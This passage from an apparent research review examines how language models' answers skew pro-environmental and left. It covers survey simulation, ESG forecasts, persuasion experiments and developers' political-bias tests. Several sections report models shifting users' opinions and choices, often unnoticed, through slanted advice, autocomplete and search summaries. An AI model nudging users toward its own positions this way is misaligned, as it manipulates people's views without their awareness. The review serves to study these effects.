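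These figures pool the six models, which can hide how little a single model's answers vary. On whether global warming is happening, the pooled answers varied almost exactly as much as people's, but Llama 3 answered yes for all 977 profiles. The variety came mostly from differences between models, since Gemma 3 averaged only 2.02 on the same three-point scale. Someone who uses a single model may therefore get much less variety than the pooled figure suggests. This depends on the model and the question, however. Mistral's answers about worry, for example, varied more than people's.

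A technical fault may explain part of the result for one question, which asked when global warming will start to harm people in the United States. Respondents could answer that it is harming them right now, but five of the six models never gave this answer for anyone. The same models attributed plenty of concern to people on other questions, so the prompt or the processing of the answers is a more likely cause than a bias about timing. The published results also include answers of 5 or 6 to questions with only three or four options, and these invalid answers inflate the simulated variance.

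Some loss of variation is unavoidable when a model is given so little information about a person. Two White, moderate, religious men of 40 with the same income can disagree about a carbon tax, but a model set to give its most probable answer will give both the same one. The traits in the regression explain only 23 percent of the variation in real answers to a given question. A perfect forecaster who gave every profile its true average would produce answers with about 77 percent less variance than those of real people. By that standard, the models' answers varied too much.

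The same traits explain 38 percent of the variation in simulated answers but only 23 percent in real ones, so the models made climate opinion more predictable from demographics than it is. This is better evidence that the models misjudge groups than the compression figure, which does not establish it alone. A campaigner who relied on such a simulation would underestimate how many conservatives support climate policy and how many liberals oppose it.

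### Gender and race together

Kim and colleagues compared White, Black and Hispanic respondents, and the models predicted that women would be more concerned than men in all three groups. This was correct for White and Hispanic respondents, but Black women in the survey were slightly less concerned than Black men. Across the whole sample, the models predicted a gender difference about half as large as the real one.

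Overall, all six models understated women's concern relative to men's. Gender was the only trait that had the same effect in every model.

The result for Black women is less certain. The sample had only 105 Black respondents, so the difference between Black men and women in the survey could be partly due to chance. The evidence that the models' gender error differs between Black and White respondents is fairly strong, with an estimate more than three times its standard error. But the researchers tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

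Some of the study's more striking findings rest on very few people. It reports that the models understated the concern of very conservative Black men by 0.19 and overstated that of very conservative Black women by 0.05. About 9 percent of the full sample was very conservative. If the share was similar among Black respondents, the survey included about ten very conservative Black men and women combined. The warning that climate campaigns may miss Black conservative men needs support from a much larger survey.

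### Why two studies disagree about Black Americans

Lee and colleagues found that models underestimated Black Americans' concern about global warming, even in the best condition, which used GPT-4 with added attitudes. Kim and colleagues found that models correctly portrayed Black respondents as more concerned than White respondents, but made the difference about twice as large as it was. Other polls also suggest that Black voters are more concerned than average. Brookings' *Black voters are more concerned about climate change than the national average* cites estimates of 6 and 10 percentage points for the difference.

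The mix of men and women is unlikely to explain the disagreement, although Kim and colleagues suggest it does because models underestimate Black men and overestimate Black women. In their results, the gap for Black women was 0.042 higher than for Black men, so even a change from 40 to 60 percent women would move the average for Black respondents by less than 0.01. Their estimate for Black compared with White respondents was larger, at 0.030.

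The content of the prompt is a better explanation. When Kim and colleagues told the models only a person's race, the models underestimated Black respondents relative to White ones. When the prompt included every trait except ideology, the error was close to zero, and adding ideology turned it into an overestimate. The tests used repeated samples of 100 respondents, perhaps ten of them Black, so the exact figures are uncertain. But they show that the direction of the error can depend on what else is in the prompt.

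The two studies also used different models, survey years and measures. Lee and colleagues compared, for instance, the simulated and real numbers of Black Americans who believe that global warming is happening. Kim and colleagues compared the error for Black respondents with the error for similar White respondents, averaged over 20 questions. If a model underestimated belief among both groups, but more among White people, both descriptions would be correct. A pollster who always raised, or always lowered, the simulated concern of Black Americans to correct the error could easily make it worse.

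### The right average with the wrong groups

A simulation can match overall public opinion but badly misrepresent the views of a minority. In an invented example, a region plans a levy on heating oil, and 80 percent of its people live in cities and 20 percent in the countryside.

| | Real support | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Countryside | 20% | 60% | 100% |
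| Whole region | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both simulations match the regional result exactly. In reality, four in five rural people oppose the levy. Simulation A shows no difference between city and countryside, so an official would think that most rural people favour the levy. Simulation B shows the correct 50-point difference but reverses it, with higher support in the countryside than in the city.

Checking the overall variance would not reveal either mistake, because 60 percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no in every column. To find them, the official would have to compare the simulation with real answers from rural people, which the simulation was supposed to replace.

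The survey company Verasight found a similar pattern when it created simulated copies of its respondents. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulated approval rating of President Trump was only about four points off overall, but the errors averaged roughly 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 points for some small groups. Verasight earns its money by surveying real people, so it has an interest in finding that simulated respondents are inaccurate.

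### Errors that change with the topic

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers had a strong bias and low variance on every topic, but that the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. They argue that researchers therefore can't measure the error once and subtract it, as they could if models always made people greener or more left-wing than they are. They call this pattern "machine bias" and conclude that models cannot yet replace people in opinion research. They share critics' distrust of simulated respondents but reject the explanation that models consistently favor certain social groups.

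Their questions were about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people, so they don't show how large the errors are on climate. Kim and colleagues' results partly fit the argument. The error for conservatives changed direction between models, but the models consistently underestimated women's concern.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, repeated the analysis with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and versions that they had trained further on German or Mexican survey data. They divided people into more than 600 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They then scored how close the simulated answers were to each group's real ones, and whether the pairs of groups that differ most in reality also differ most in the simulation. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

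The median score was about 0.83 for closeness but only 0.06 for the pattern of differences between groups. Even models whose groups differed as much as real ones rarely got the pattern right. More variety alone would therefore not fix the compression, because the variety also has to be in the right groups. Chance differences between such narrow groups would lower the pattern score even for a perfect simulation, but probably not to nearly zero.

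The additional training made the Mexican average more accurate, but not the differences within Mexico. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found a similar limit in 30 European countries. When the prompt gave only age, birth year and gender, the model's country averages did not correlate with the real ones (−0.03). Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52, but further personal details brought no consistent improvement, and the answers hardly reflected differences between individuals in the same country.

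This suggests that the models used a general impression of each country, which may also be why country personas sometimes moved answers closer to the United Nations climate survey that Locatelli and colleagues used. Wang tested two small, older models using a survey that did not cover climate. The German benchmark's roles based on attitude types are an easier test in one respect, because the prompt stated some of the person's environmental views.

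### Asking for percentages

A pollster can also ask a model directly what share of a group would choose each answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared this method with simulating individual respondents. They used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, gender and whether people were White. For every question and group, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as a member of the group and separately estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

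The estimated percentages were closer to the real distribution than the simulated individuals' answers in 77 percent of the 1,680 cases. On the normalised Wasserstein distance, where 0 is a perfect match, their error averaged about 0.09, roughly half that of the simulated individuals. When the model played individuals, it often gave the same answer all 20 times, which made a divided group look unanimous. The estimated percentages showed slightly too much disagreement. Simulated individuals did better only in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous. Meister and colleagues' results for GPT-4, described earlier, are consistent with these findings.

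The model was still less accurate for conservatives when asked for percentages. The error in the average answer was 0.065 larger for very conservative groups than for moderates, and 0.013 larger for very liberal groups than for moderates. The study measured the size of the error but not its direction, so it cannot confirm that the model made conservatives too right-wing. Race made little difference to accuracy, but the researchers put all non-White Americans in one group, which would hide an error that affects only Black people.

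A statistical model given only the wording of a question and the group could also predict about half of the variation in the estimates' error, while the same approach failed for simulated individuals. A pollster could therefore use the language model where its estimates are likely to be accurate and survey real people elsewhere. The test covered only one small model, GPT-4o-mini. The survey's results were published several months before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may have included them. Percentages also can't replace interviews in which a researcher asks follow-up questions.

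### When a small survey is better

Even an accurate simulation is useful only if it outperforms simpler methods. Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, had several models predict people's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions from the World Values Survey. The best, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 71 percent of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical method that runs on an ordinary computer, was right 72 percent of the time after training on about 940 respondents, 1 percent of the survey. In Wang's study, averaging neighbouring countries' opinions predicted a country's opinions more accurately than any of the model's simulations.

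Language models can answer questions nobody has asked before, which makes them useful for trying out a questionnaire or finding questions on which groups might disagree. But *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey and found that even a small or heavily skewed sample of humans could come closer to public opinion than the models did. This is a reason to ask at least some of the people affected before deciding on a real climate policy.

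## Whether the skew reaches advice and changes judgements

A model gives a skewed survey answer if it agrees more strongly than most people that everyone should fly less. The skew has reached its advice if it also tells a user to go on holiday by train when most human advisers would have suggested a flight. The user may then think worse of flying, which is a changed opinion, or take the train, which is changed behaviour. Evidence for one of these four steps is weak evidence for the next, because people ignore much of the advice they get and often don't act on their opinions.

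There is plenty of evidence that language models give skewed answers, but studies of advice usually lack a human benchmark, most experiments on opinions use models that researchers told to take a side, and very few studies observe behaviour outside an experiment. The most ambitious attempt to follow the skew from answers to behaviour is about investment.

### Models in the role of investors

Many investors judge companies by environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria as well as by their finances. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, took ESG questions from two existing surveys. One covered professional managers of share funds around the world. The other covered individual US investors who were clients of the investment company Vanguard, with about 2,000 responses in each of six rounds between 2021 and 2023.

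Li and Yu refer to ten models, but their results list twelve, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. They prompted each model to answer as a fund manager or a retail investor at the time of the original survey. Each model answered every question 100 times. The last two rows of the table compare the models with retail investors, and the other rows compare them with fund managers.

| Question | People | Average model | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
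|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial importance of eight environmental and social issues (0 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| Financial importance of greenhouse gas emissions (0 to 4) | 2.50 | 3.41 | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| Rank of environmental and social performance among six sources of company value (1 is highest) | 5.01 | 4.63 | 5.23 | 6.00 |
| Expected share performance of companies with good records (−2 to 2) | 0.57 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
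| Would accept a lower return for a better record | 26% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Main reason for ESG investing is that it is right | 24% | 61% | 93% | 100% |
| Very or extremely concerned about climate change | 49% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average model was more favourable to ESG on every question. The gap in financial importance was about 0.9 points for emissions and for ecological impacts such as water use, but under 0.3 for demographic diversity and under 0.1 for the treatment of suppliers. A general left lean alone should have produced a wide gap on diversity too.

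Older and newer models differ in ways the averages don't show. Li and Yu say that every major model gave environmental and social performance more weight than the managers did, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked it lower. GPT-5's rating of financial importance matched the managers' exactly, and GPT-4.1's was lower, at 2.10. Google's models don't follow this trend, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a higher rating (3.52) than Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.81).

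GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 still differed from people on values. Both were willing to accept a lower return, while a third of the managers refused any sacrifice and another 40 percent thought none was necessary. But the models nearly always chose to give up only 1 to 10 basis points (0.01 to 0.1 percentage points) a year. At the returns they expected, that would reduce the value of a $10,000 investment by at most about $180 over ten years.

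Because the prompts assigned a role, the study mainly tests how well models portray investors. Li and Yu also removed the role for four older OpenAI models. Most of the models' answers became more favourable to ESG, and their average rating of financial importance rose from 2.75 to 2.93. This suggests that the older models' default answers were skewed too, but Li and Yu did not run this check on GPT-5.

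Li and Yu also emphasise how uniform the models were compared with people. Part of that uniformity comes from their method, because they kept the temperature as low as they could and compared the models' averages with individual investors' views.

### What the forecasts mean for 10,000 dollars

The retail investors expected the US stock market to return 7.13 percent a year over the next ten years and a diversified ESG portfolio to return 5.20 percent. The models expected 6.80 and 6.60 percent on average. At a yearly return of *r*, an investment of 10,000 dollars grows to 10,000 × (1 + *r*)¹⁰ dollars in ten years. The expected cost of choosing ESG over the market is the difference between the two final amounts, which the table rounds to the nearest ten dollars.

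| Source of forecast | Market after ten years | ESG after ten years | Expected cost of ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail investors | $19,910 | $16,600 | $3,310 |
| Average model | $19,310 | $18,950 | $360 |
| GPT-5 | $19,380 | $18,680 | $700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $20,610 | $19,670 | $940 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $22,140 | $22,240 | −$100 |

The expected cost of choosing ESG over the market falls from about $3,300 using the investors' forecasts to about $360 using the average model's. Roughly four fifths of the drop comes from the models' higher forecast for ESG, and the rest from their lower forecast for the market. Only three of the 11 models that gave figures expected ESG to do better than the market, although Li and Yu write that the models reverse the investors' ranking.

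Suppose an investor would give up 500 dollars of expected gain to own companies that fit their values. They would choose the market if they relied on the forecasts of retail investors, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, but ESG if they relied on the average model's. A forecast can therefore change an investor's choice without any recommendation, and the investor may not notice a skew in a figure that looks neutral.

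Nobody knows yet which forecast is most accurate, so the gap does not show that the models are wrong. It also does not show what they would advise, because Li and Yu did not ask them to recommend a fund. A chatbot recommending one might also mention fees, risk or the user's plans for the money.

### Advice to companies

Organisations use language models to draft sustainability policies and reports, and the model they choose can affect the result. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) gave questionnaires about AI and sustainability to 105 people, and 100 times each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. On a six-point scale of how well AI and sustainability go together, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 and Llama 5.52.

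The models also differed from the human respondents on whom to trust to develop AI in the interest of sustainable development. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek expressed the most confidence in governments and technology companies, while the respondents trusted those two least and had the most confidence in universities and international research organisations. A company that asks one of these models who should oversee its use of AI might therefore get an answer that many of its staff or customers would distrust.

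Bush and colleagues then asked each of the five models to divide a budget of one million between a greener supply chain and the use of AI in advertising. All five gave more to the supply chain, from 541,000 for DeepSeek to 727,500 for Llama. Switching between those two models would move almost a fifth of the budget.

When Bush and colleagues asked whether sustainability or AI was more important, DeepSeek favoured sustainability significantly more than Mistral did. However, DeepSeek gave the green project less money (541,000 against Mistral's 599,000). A skewed survey answer may therefore not carry over to advice, even on the same subject.

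The people in the study did not do the budget task, so the models' preference for the green project may not be a skew. Many managers might also prefer improving a supply chain to buying advertising software. The models also had to give two numbers without an explanation, whereas a manager would normally want to know what each project costs and earns.

Something similar could happen in sustainability reporting, where a company has to decide which issues matter enough to include. In Li and Yu's results, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated emissions as one of the two most important of the eight issues, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them among the least important. A company that relied on such ratings could change the focus of its report by updating to a newer model. However, the models rated these issues for companies in general, and might rank them differently after reading about a particular business.

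### Advice to households

Kunkel and colleagues found that models recommend household changes that would cut emissions, but they did not test the advice on users. Remshard and colleagues tested how such advice affects people. They randomly assigned 1,201 climate-concerned Americans to discuss climate actions with a specialised chatbot, discuss them with a plain chatbot, search the web or do nothing. The specialised chatbot had information on how much carbon dioxide various actions save and instructions to tailor its advice to the user.

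Afterwards, everyone ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions and said which they intended to take. In the table, a lower ranking error means better knowledge, and higher figures in the other columns mean stronger intentions or support.

| Group | Ranking error | Intention to take high-impact actions | Support for climate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 | 85.8 |
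| Plain chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 | 84.6 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 | 85.6 |
| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 | 85.3 |

The specialised chatbot improved people's rankings compared with the plain chatbot or doing nothing, but not significantly compared with a web search. It also led to stronger intentions than the web search, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Its advantage in intentions over doing nothing just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and its advantage over the plain chatbot was not significant. People's better knowledge of the actions did not explain their stronger intentions.

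The plain chatbot is more informative about a default skew, because the researchers gave it no information or instructions about the climate. People who talked to it had almost the same intentions and policy support afterwards as those who did nothing. This is good evidence that one ordinary conversation about saving emissions does little to change the opinions of people who already care about the climate. It might have more effect on people who don't, because the participants' support for climate policies was already high and had little room to rise.

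### Chatbots told to promote environmental action

Researchers have more often studied models told to change people's minds than the effect of a model's default skew. Their experiments show how far such a chatbot can shift opinions on the environment, which is probably further than a default skew would.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, ran the same experiment on real and simulated people. They recruited about 1,200 American adults and analysed data from 1,129. They used each participant's traits to create a simulated copy, and also simulated 1,200 invented people. Everyone either read a persuasive text about climate change and plastic or had a five-round conversation with a chatbot. With some participants, the chatbot first asked about their lives and their views on the climate. The text or chatbot used one of four strategies, such as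 appealing to moral duty or asking people to picture their future selves.

The real participants hardly changed. In one comparison, their intention to act more sustainably rose by 0.7 percent of the scale, against 10.7 percent for the simulated copies and 18.7 percent for the invented people. After the standard conversation, support for climate policy rose by 1.4 percent of the scale among the real participants, 5.0 percent among the simulated copies and 10.1 percent among the invented people. Simulated participants even changed their reports of how much single-use plastic they had consumed by about a fifth of the scale, although a short conversation can't alter past consumption.

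When Doudkin and colleagues analysed the real people separately, most effects of the chatbots and strategies were close to zero. Two were barely statistically significant, and with so many outcomes and strategies, chance could easily produce two such results. The comparison group also read a persuasive text, so the experiment mostly shows that a conversation adds little to a text. The researchers did not follow up later to check whether even the small changes lasted.

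These results are a reason not to use simulated people to estimate how much a skewed chatbot influences real users. A company that tested its chatbot this way could overestimate its effect on users' intentions by a factor of 15.

The same team got better results with a more engaging format. In *OceanChat*, Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes (2025) had chatbots speak as an animated beluga whale, jellyfish and seahorse. According to MIT Media Lab's *OceanChat* page, in an experiment with 900 people, the characters increased sustainable intentions, the choice of sustainable products and belief in climate change more than static material did. They were less successful at increasing support for climate policy. The gains were linked to empathy and to how much people liked the characters, neither of which an ordinary chatbot's green lean would reproduce. The team lists long-term tracking as an idea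 for future versions, so it is unknown whether the gains lasted.

Experiments with sceptics included a follow-up. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked people for their main reservation about climate change and had a model address it. An earlier version of the paper lists 1,947 people with reservations, of whom 15 percent thought climate change had natural causes and 10 percent felt overwhelmed. Remshard and colleagues report that about 36 percent of the effect remained after a month.

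Hornsey and colleagues, in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, ran two experiments in which climate sceptics talked to ChatGPT. In the first, with 949 people, the conversations made participants slightly less confident in their sceptical views and slightly more willing to act. In the second, with 333 people, support for climate policy also rose modestly. According to Remshard and colleagues, the effect had disappeared two weeks later.

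A single conversation therefore seems to have a small and mostly temporary effect, even when the chatbot has a persuasive goal and the subject is receptive. None of these experiments tested whether such effects add up over the many conversations that daily users have.

### Political conversations without an instruction to persuade

An ordinary chatbot may have a political lean without being told to persuade users. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) had Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. People who talked to a slanted model were more likely to shift toward its views than those who talked to the neutral one, even when this went against their own party's usual position.

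The slanted models also affected decisions about public spending, in an experiment with no real money at stake. Compared with the neutral model, the liberal one significantly changed Democrats' choices in all four areas tested (public safety, veterans, education and welfare). It changed Republicans' choices on public safety and education.

On topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal model had no further effect. This suggests that a model's default lean can change opinions without any instruction to do so. But the neutral model was the control, so the experiment doesn't show how far people would have moved after thinking about the topic for a few minutes on their own.

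Evidence seems to matter more than a persuasive manner. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes follow-up work to an experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories. The conversations worked when the chatbot gave facts and alternative explanations that addressed a person's own reasons for believing. The effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade without counterevidence. If this holds for policy, a chatbot will change few minds just by sounding pro-environment, but could change more by mentioning mainly the evidence for one side.

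An early study of how chatbots treat people from different backgrounds had sceptics talk to a chatbot about climate change. They were disappointed with the conversation but left it more supportive of the scientific consensus, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *What Happened When Climate Deniers Met An AI Chatbot?* identifies the model as GPT-3, from 2020. The sceptics moved toward a well-established fact, so the result is stronger evidence that chatbots can spread knowledge than that they can spread a preference for particular policies.

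### Writing and searching with AI

A model can also affect people's opinions while helping them with another task, such as writing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about a social issue while a writing assistant, set to favour one side, suggested how to continue their sentences. Both their texts and their answers to a survey afterwards moved toward that side, and most participants did not notice the slant.

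The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, much more than the real participants moved in Doudkin and colleagues' experiment, though the topics and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

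Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than showing people ready-made arguments. The researchers attribute this to users writing the slanted views themselves, since psychologists have found that writing in favour of a view can change the writer's own attitude.

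*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented. An assistant might offer someone writing about a new road three points about noise and wildlife and none about journey times. The writer could reject any point they thought false and still end up with a one-sided text. The study was not strictly causal. Its assistant also had strong opinions, so a milder default lean may have less effect.

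When a model rewrites a finished text, it can change the opinion expressed without changing the writer's own. Readers could then mistake the model's slant for a change in public opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measures the change in expressed opinion by subtracting the opinion in a person's original text from the opinion in the social media post a model makes from it. In one check, the researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 12B seven versions of the instructions, from strongly conservative through neutral to strongly liberal. The measure picked up the slant: as the instructions became more liberal, the rewritten posts became more favourable to Hillary Clinton and less favourable to Donald Trump.

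Search engines show AI-written text even to people who don't use chatbots. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than those who saw none. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle increased its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. The researchers varied the summaries' stance, so the experiment shows that slanted summaries can influence people but doesn't test whether real summaries are slanted.

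In most of these experiments, a researcher chose the model's slant. The experiments show that people's opinions can shift toward a model's position, sometimes without their noticing. To estimate the effect of the default green skew, researchers would have to compare people who use an unmodified assistant to write about a fuel tax with people who write about it alone.

### From opinions to behaviour

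Most of the environmental experiments measured intentions, which are easier to change than habits. *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science* (Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, 2025) is an exception, because it recorded what people did on an imitation social media site. Llama 3 70B rewrote the headlines of climate science articles to suit sceptics better while keeping the headlines accurate. The abstract reports that the 2,000 participants bookmarked and upvoted these articles more often, and that the effect was strongest among the most sceptical. People who engaged with the articles as a result also moved toward the scientific consensus. However, bookmarking and upvoting take much less effort and money than changes such as replacing a boiler.

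The best attempt to find an effect outside an experiment is the second half of Li and Yu's paper, which studies stock analysts whose recommendations many investors follow. They collected 36,018 reports that 973 analysts at 19 brokerage firms published in 2023 and 2024. They kept the 32,516 reports by 811 analysts who had made recommendations both before and after a report, so that they could compare the two.

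Li and Yu used a commercial detector, Pangram, to find reports with AI-written text. It divides a long document into sections, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one and combines the results. It found AI text in 105 reports, or 0.3 percent, by 59 analysts. It classed 29 of these reports as fully AI-written and 33 as mainly human-written.

Because the detector flagged only 105 reports, its errors matter a great deal. Li and Yu chose Pangram because it can keep its false-positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, at or below 0.5 percent. At 0.5 percent, it would wrongly flag about 163 reports in this collection, more than it flagged in total. The actual rate must have been lower, but even at 0.1 percent, about 33 of the 105 would be false positives. The detector also misses reports by analysts who use a chatbot for research but write the text themselves.

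About 70 percent of the reports with AI text discussed ESG or sustainability, compared with 36 percent of the others. The reports with AI text averaged 4.4 sentences on the subject, against 1.3 in the others. This could be because models tend to bring up ESG, or because analysts write the financial forecasts themselves and leave routine sustainability sections to a chatbot. The detector might also be more likely to flag formulaic sustainability prose as AI text.

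The analysts' recommendations changed too. Companies they rated "buy" had an average ESG score of 4.17 from the rating firm MSCI before the first detected AI text and 4.52 afterwards. For companies they upgraded, the average rose from 4.24 to 4.49. But the average also rose for companies they rated "sell", from 4.34 to 4.45, and for those they downgraded, from 4.29 to 4.45. These last two increases were not statistically significant, but part of the change may still reflect a general rise in ESG scores rather than a new preference for high-scoring companies.

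Li and Yu's regression handles this problem better. It compares each recommendation with the median recommendation of other analysts covering the same company, on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". It also adjusts for lasting differences among analysts and among companies, and for changes over time that affect everyone. The estimated change in an analyst's optimism after the first AI text is −0.412 + 0.0788 × the company's MSCI score.

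The formula gives a fall of about 0.25 steps for a company with a score of 2.0, near the bottom of the sample, a fall of 0.06 for an average company (4.45), and a rise of 0.10 for one near the top (6.5). By this measure, the analysts became more pessimistic about low-scoring companies but not much more optimistic about high-scoring ones. With scores from another rating firm, LSEG, the rise at the top and the fall at the bottom are about equal. Either way, the change is a fraction of one step. Only about 2.4 percent of the recommendations in the MSCI regression came after an analyst's first detected AI text.

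The design cannot show that the models caused the change. Analysts were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have changed when they started using it. For example, a brokerage firm might introduce AI tools and new sustainability guidelines in the same year. AI text in one report also doesn't show that the analyst consulted a model about later recommendations for other companies. The results are therefore only suggestive evidence that the skew influences professional judgements.

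A better test would use an interruption that analysts did not choose. Li and Yu describe research by Bertomeu and colleagues on Italy's sudden ban of ChatGPT, which compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. After the ban, the analysts in Italy issued fewer and less accurate forecasts. The same comparison could show whether they also became less favourable to companies with high ESG scores.

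Even if the models influenced the analysts, the effect may not persist. Analysts who wrote reports in 2023 and 2024 could not have used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, which rate the financial importance of environmental and social issues much as fund managers do. If the skew caused the change in recommendations, that change should be smaller among analysts who use these two models than among those who use models with a larger skew.

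## What developers, governments and organisations do about the skew

OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their models treat the two sides of American politics alike, and the US government requires the models it buys to be neutral. These efforts address political lean in general, and climate and energy are just two of the many topics they cover. Neither company's test compares a model's answers with a population survey, and the government's guidance doesn't require such a comparison, so a model could satisfy all three and still give more pro-environmental answers than the public does.

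### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias. At the time, the company promised objectivity by default, with the user in control, in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. To measure bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, such as energy independence, immigration and parenting. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side.

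GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate sides
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The older models scored at worst 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower, a drop of only 0.03 or 0.04 on the full scale. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

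Strongly charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative asker moved the answers furthest. These findings can both be true because the first concerns how one-sided the answers were and the second how far they moved. If a model starts on the left, a conservative asker may move its answers a long way and leave them near the middle, while a liberal asker only has to move them a little to make them one-sided.

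OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one in a thousand were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to a tenth of the political ones.

OpenAI's test is not designed to detect the skew in the German survey. A model that ticks "strongly disagree" on economic growth is marked down for expressing its own opinion, but it would also be marked down for any other option, so the overall score doesn't show which way it leans. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search and began with US English, although it reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. A GPT-5 model graded the GPT-5 models, so any slant it fails to detect in its own writing would not be counted.

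In the *Washington Post*'s June 2026 test, four fifths of the answers from the later GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. OpenAI's test used different models and questions, but a low score on its scale does not guarantee that outsiders will find the answers balanced.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the aim of even-handedness, which means engaging with opposing views in equal depth and quality. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, and it should use neutral terms and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise.

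Anthropic tested whether models treat opposing political views equally, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair make the same kind of request, such as for a persuasive essay, from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies on whether both were equally helpful, whether each acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Tested with a system prompt |
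|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | Yes |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Anthropic gave each model its own system prompt where one was publicly available. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the ranking doesn't quite compare the products people use.

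The even-handedness score compares a model's two replies with each other. A model that writes equally good essays for and against a fuel tax gets full marks, even if it would support the tax when asked about it. Some of the prompts ask for the model's opinion, but the score averages them with the essays, stories and jokes. This may be why Gemini seldom mentioned opposing views in this test but nearly always gave both sides in the *Post*'s test, where the questions didn't assign it a side.

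The choice of grader made a moderate difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. The two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted polite replies that didn't do the requested task.

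Anthropic lists other limits: the prompts mostly concern current US politics, each conversation has a single reply, and every topic counts equally. It suggests an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion. Surveys would then help decide how much each topic counts, but the test would still measure balance between two sides rather than agreement with the public.

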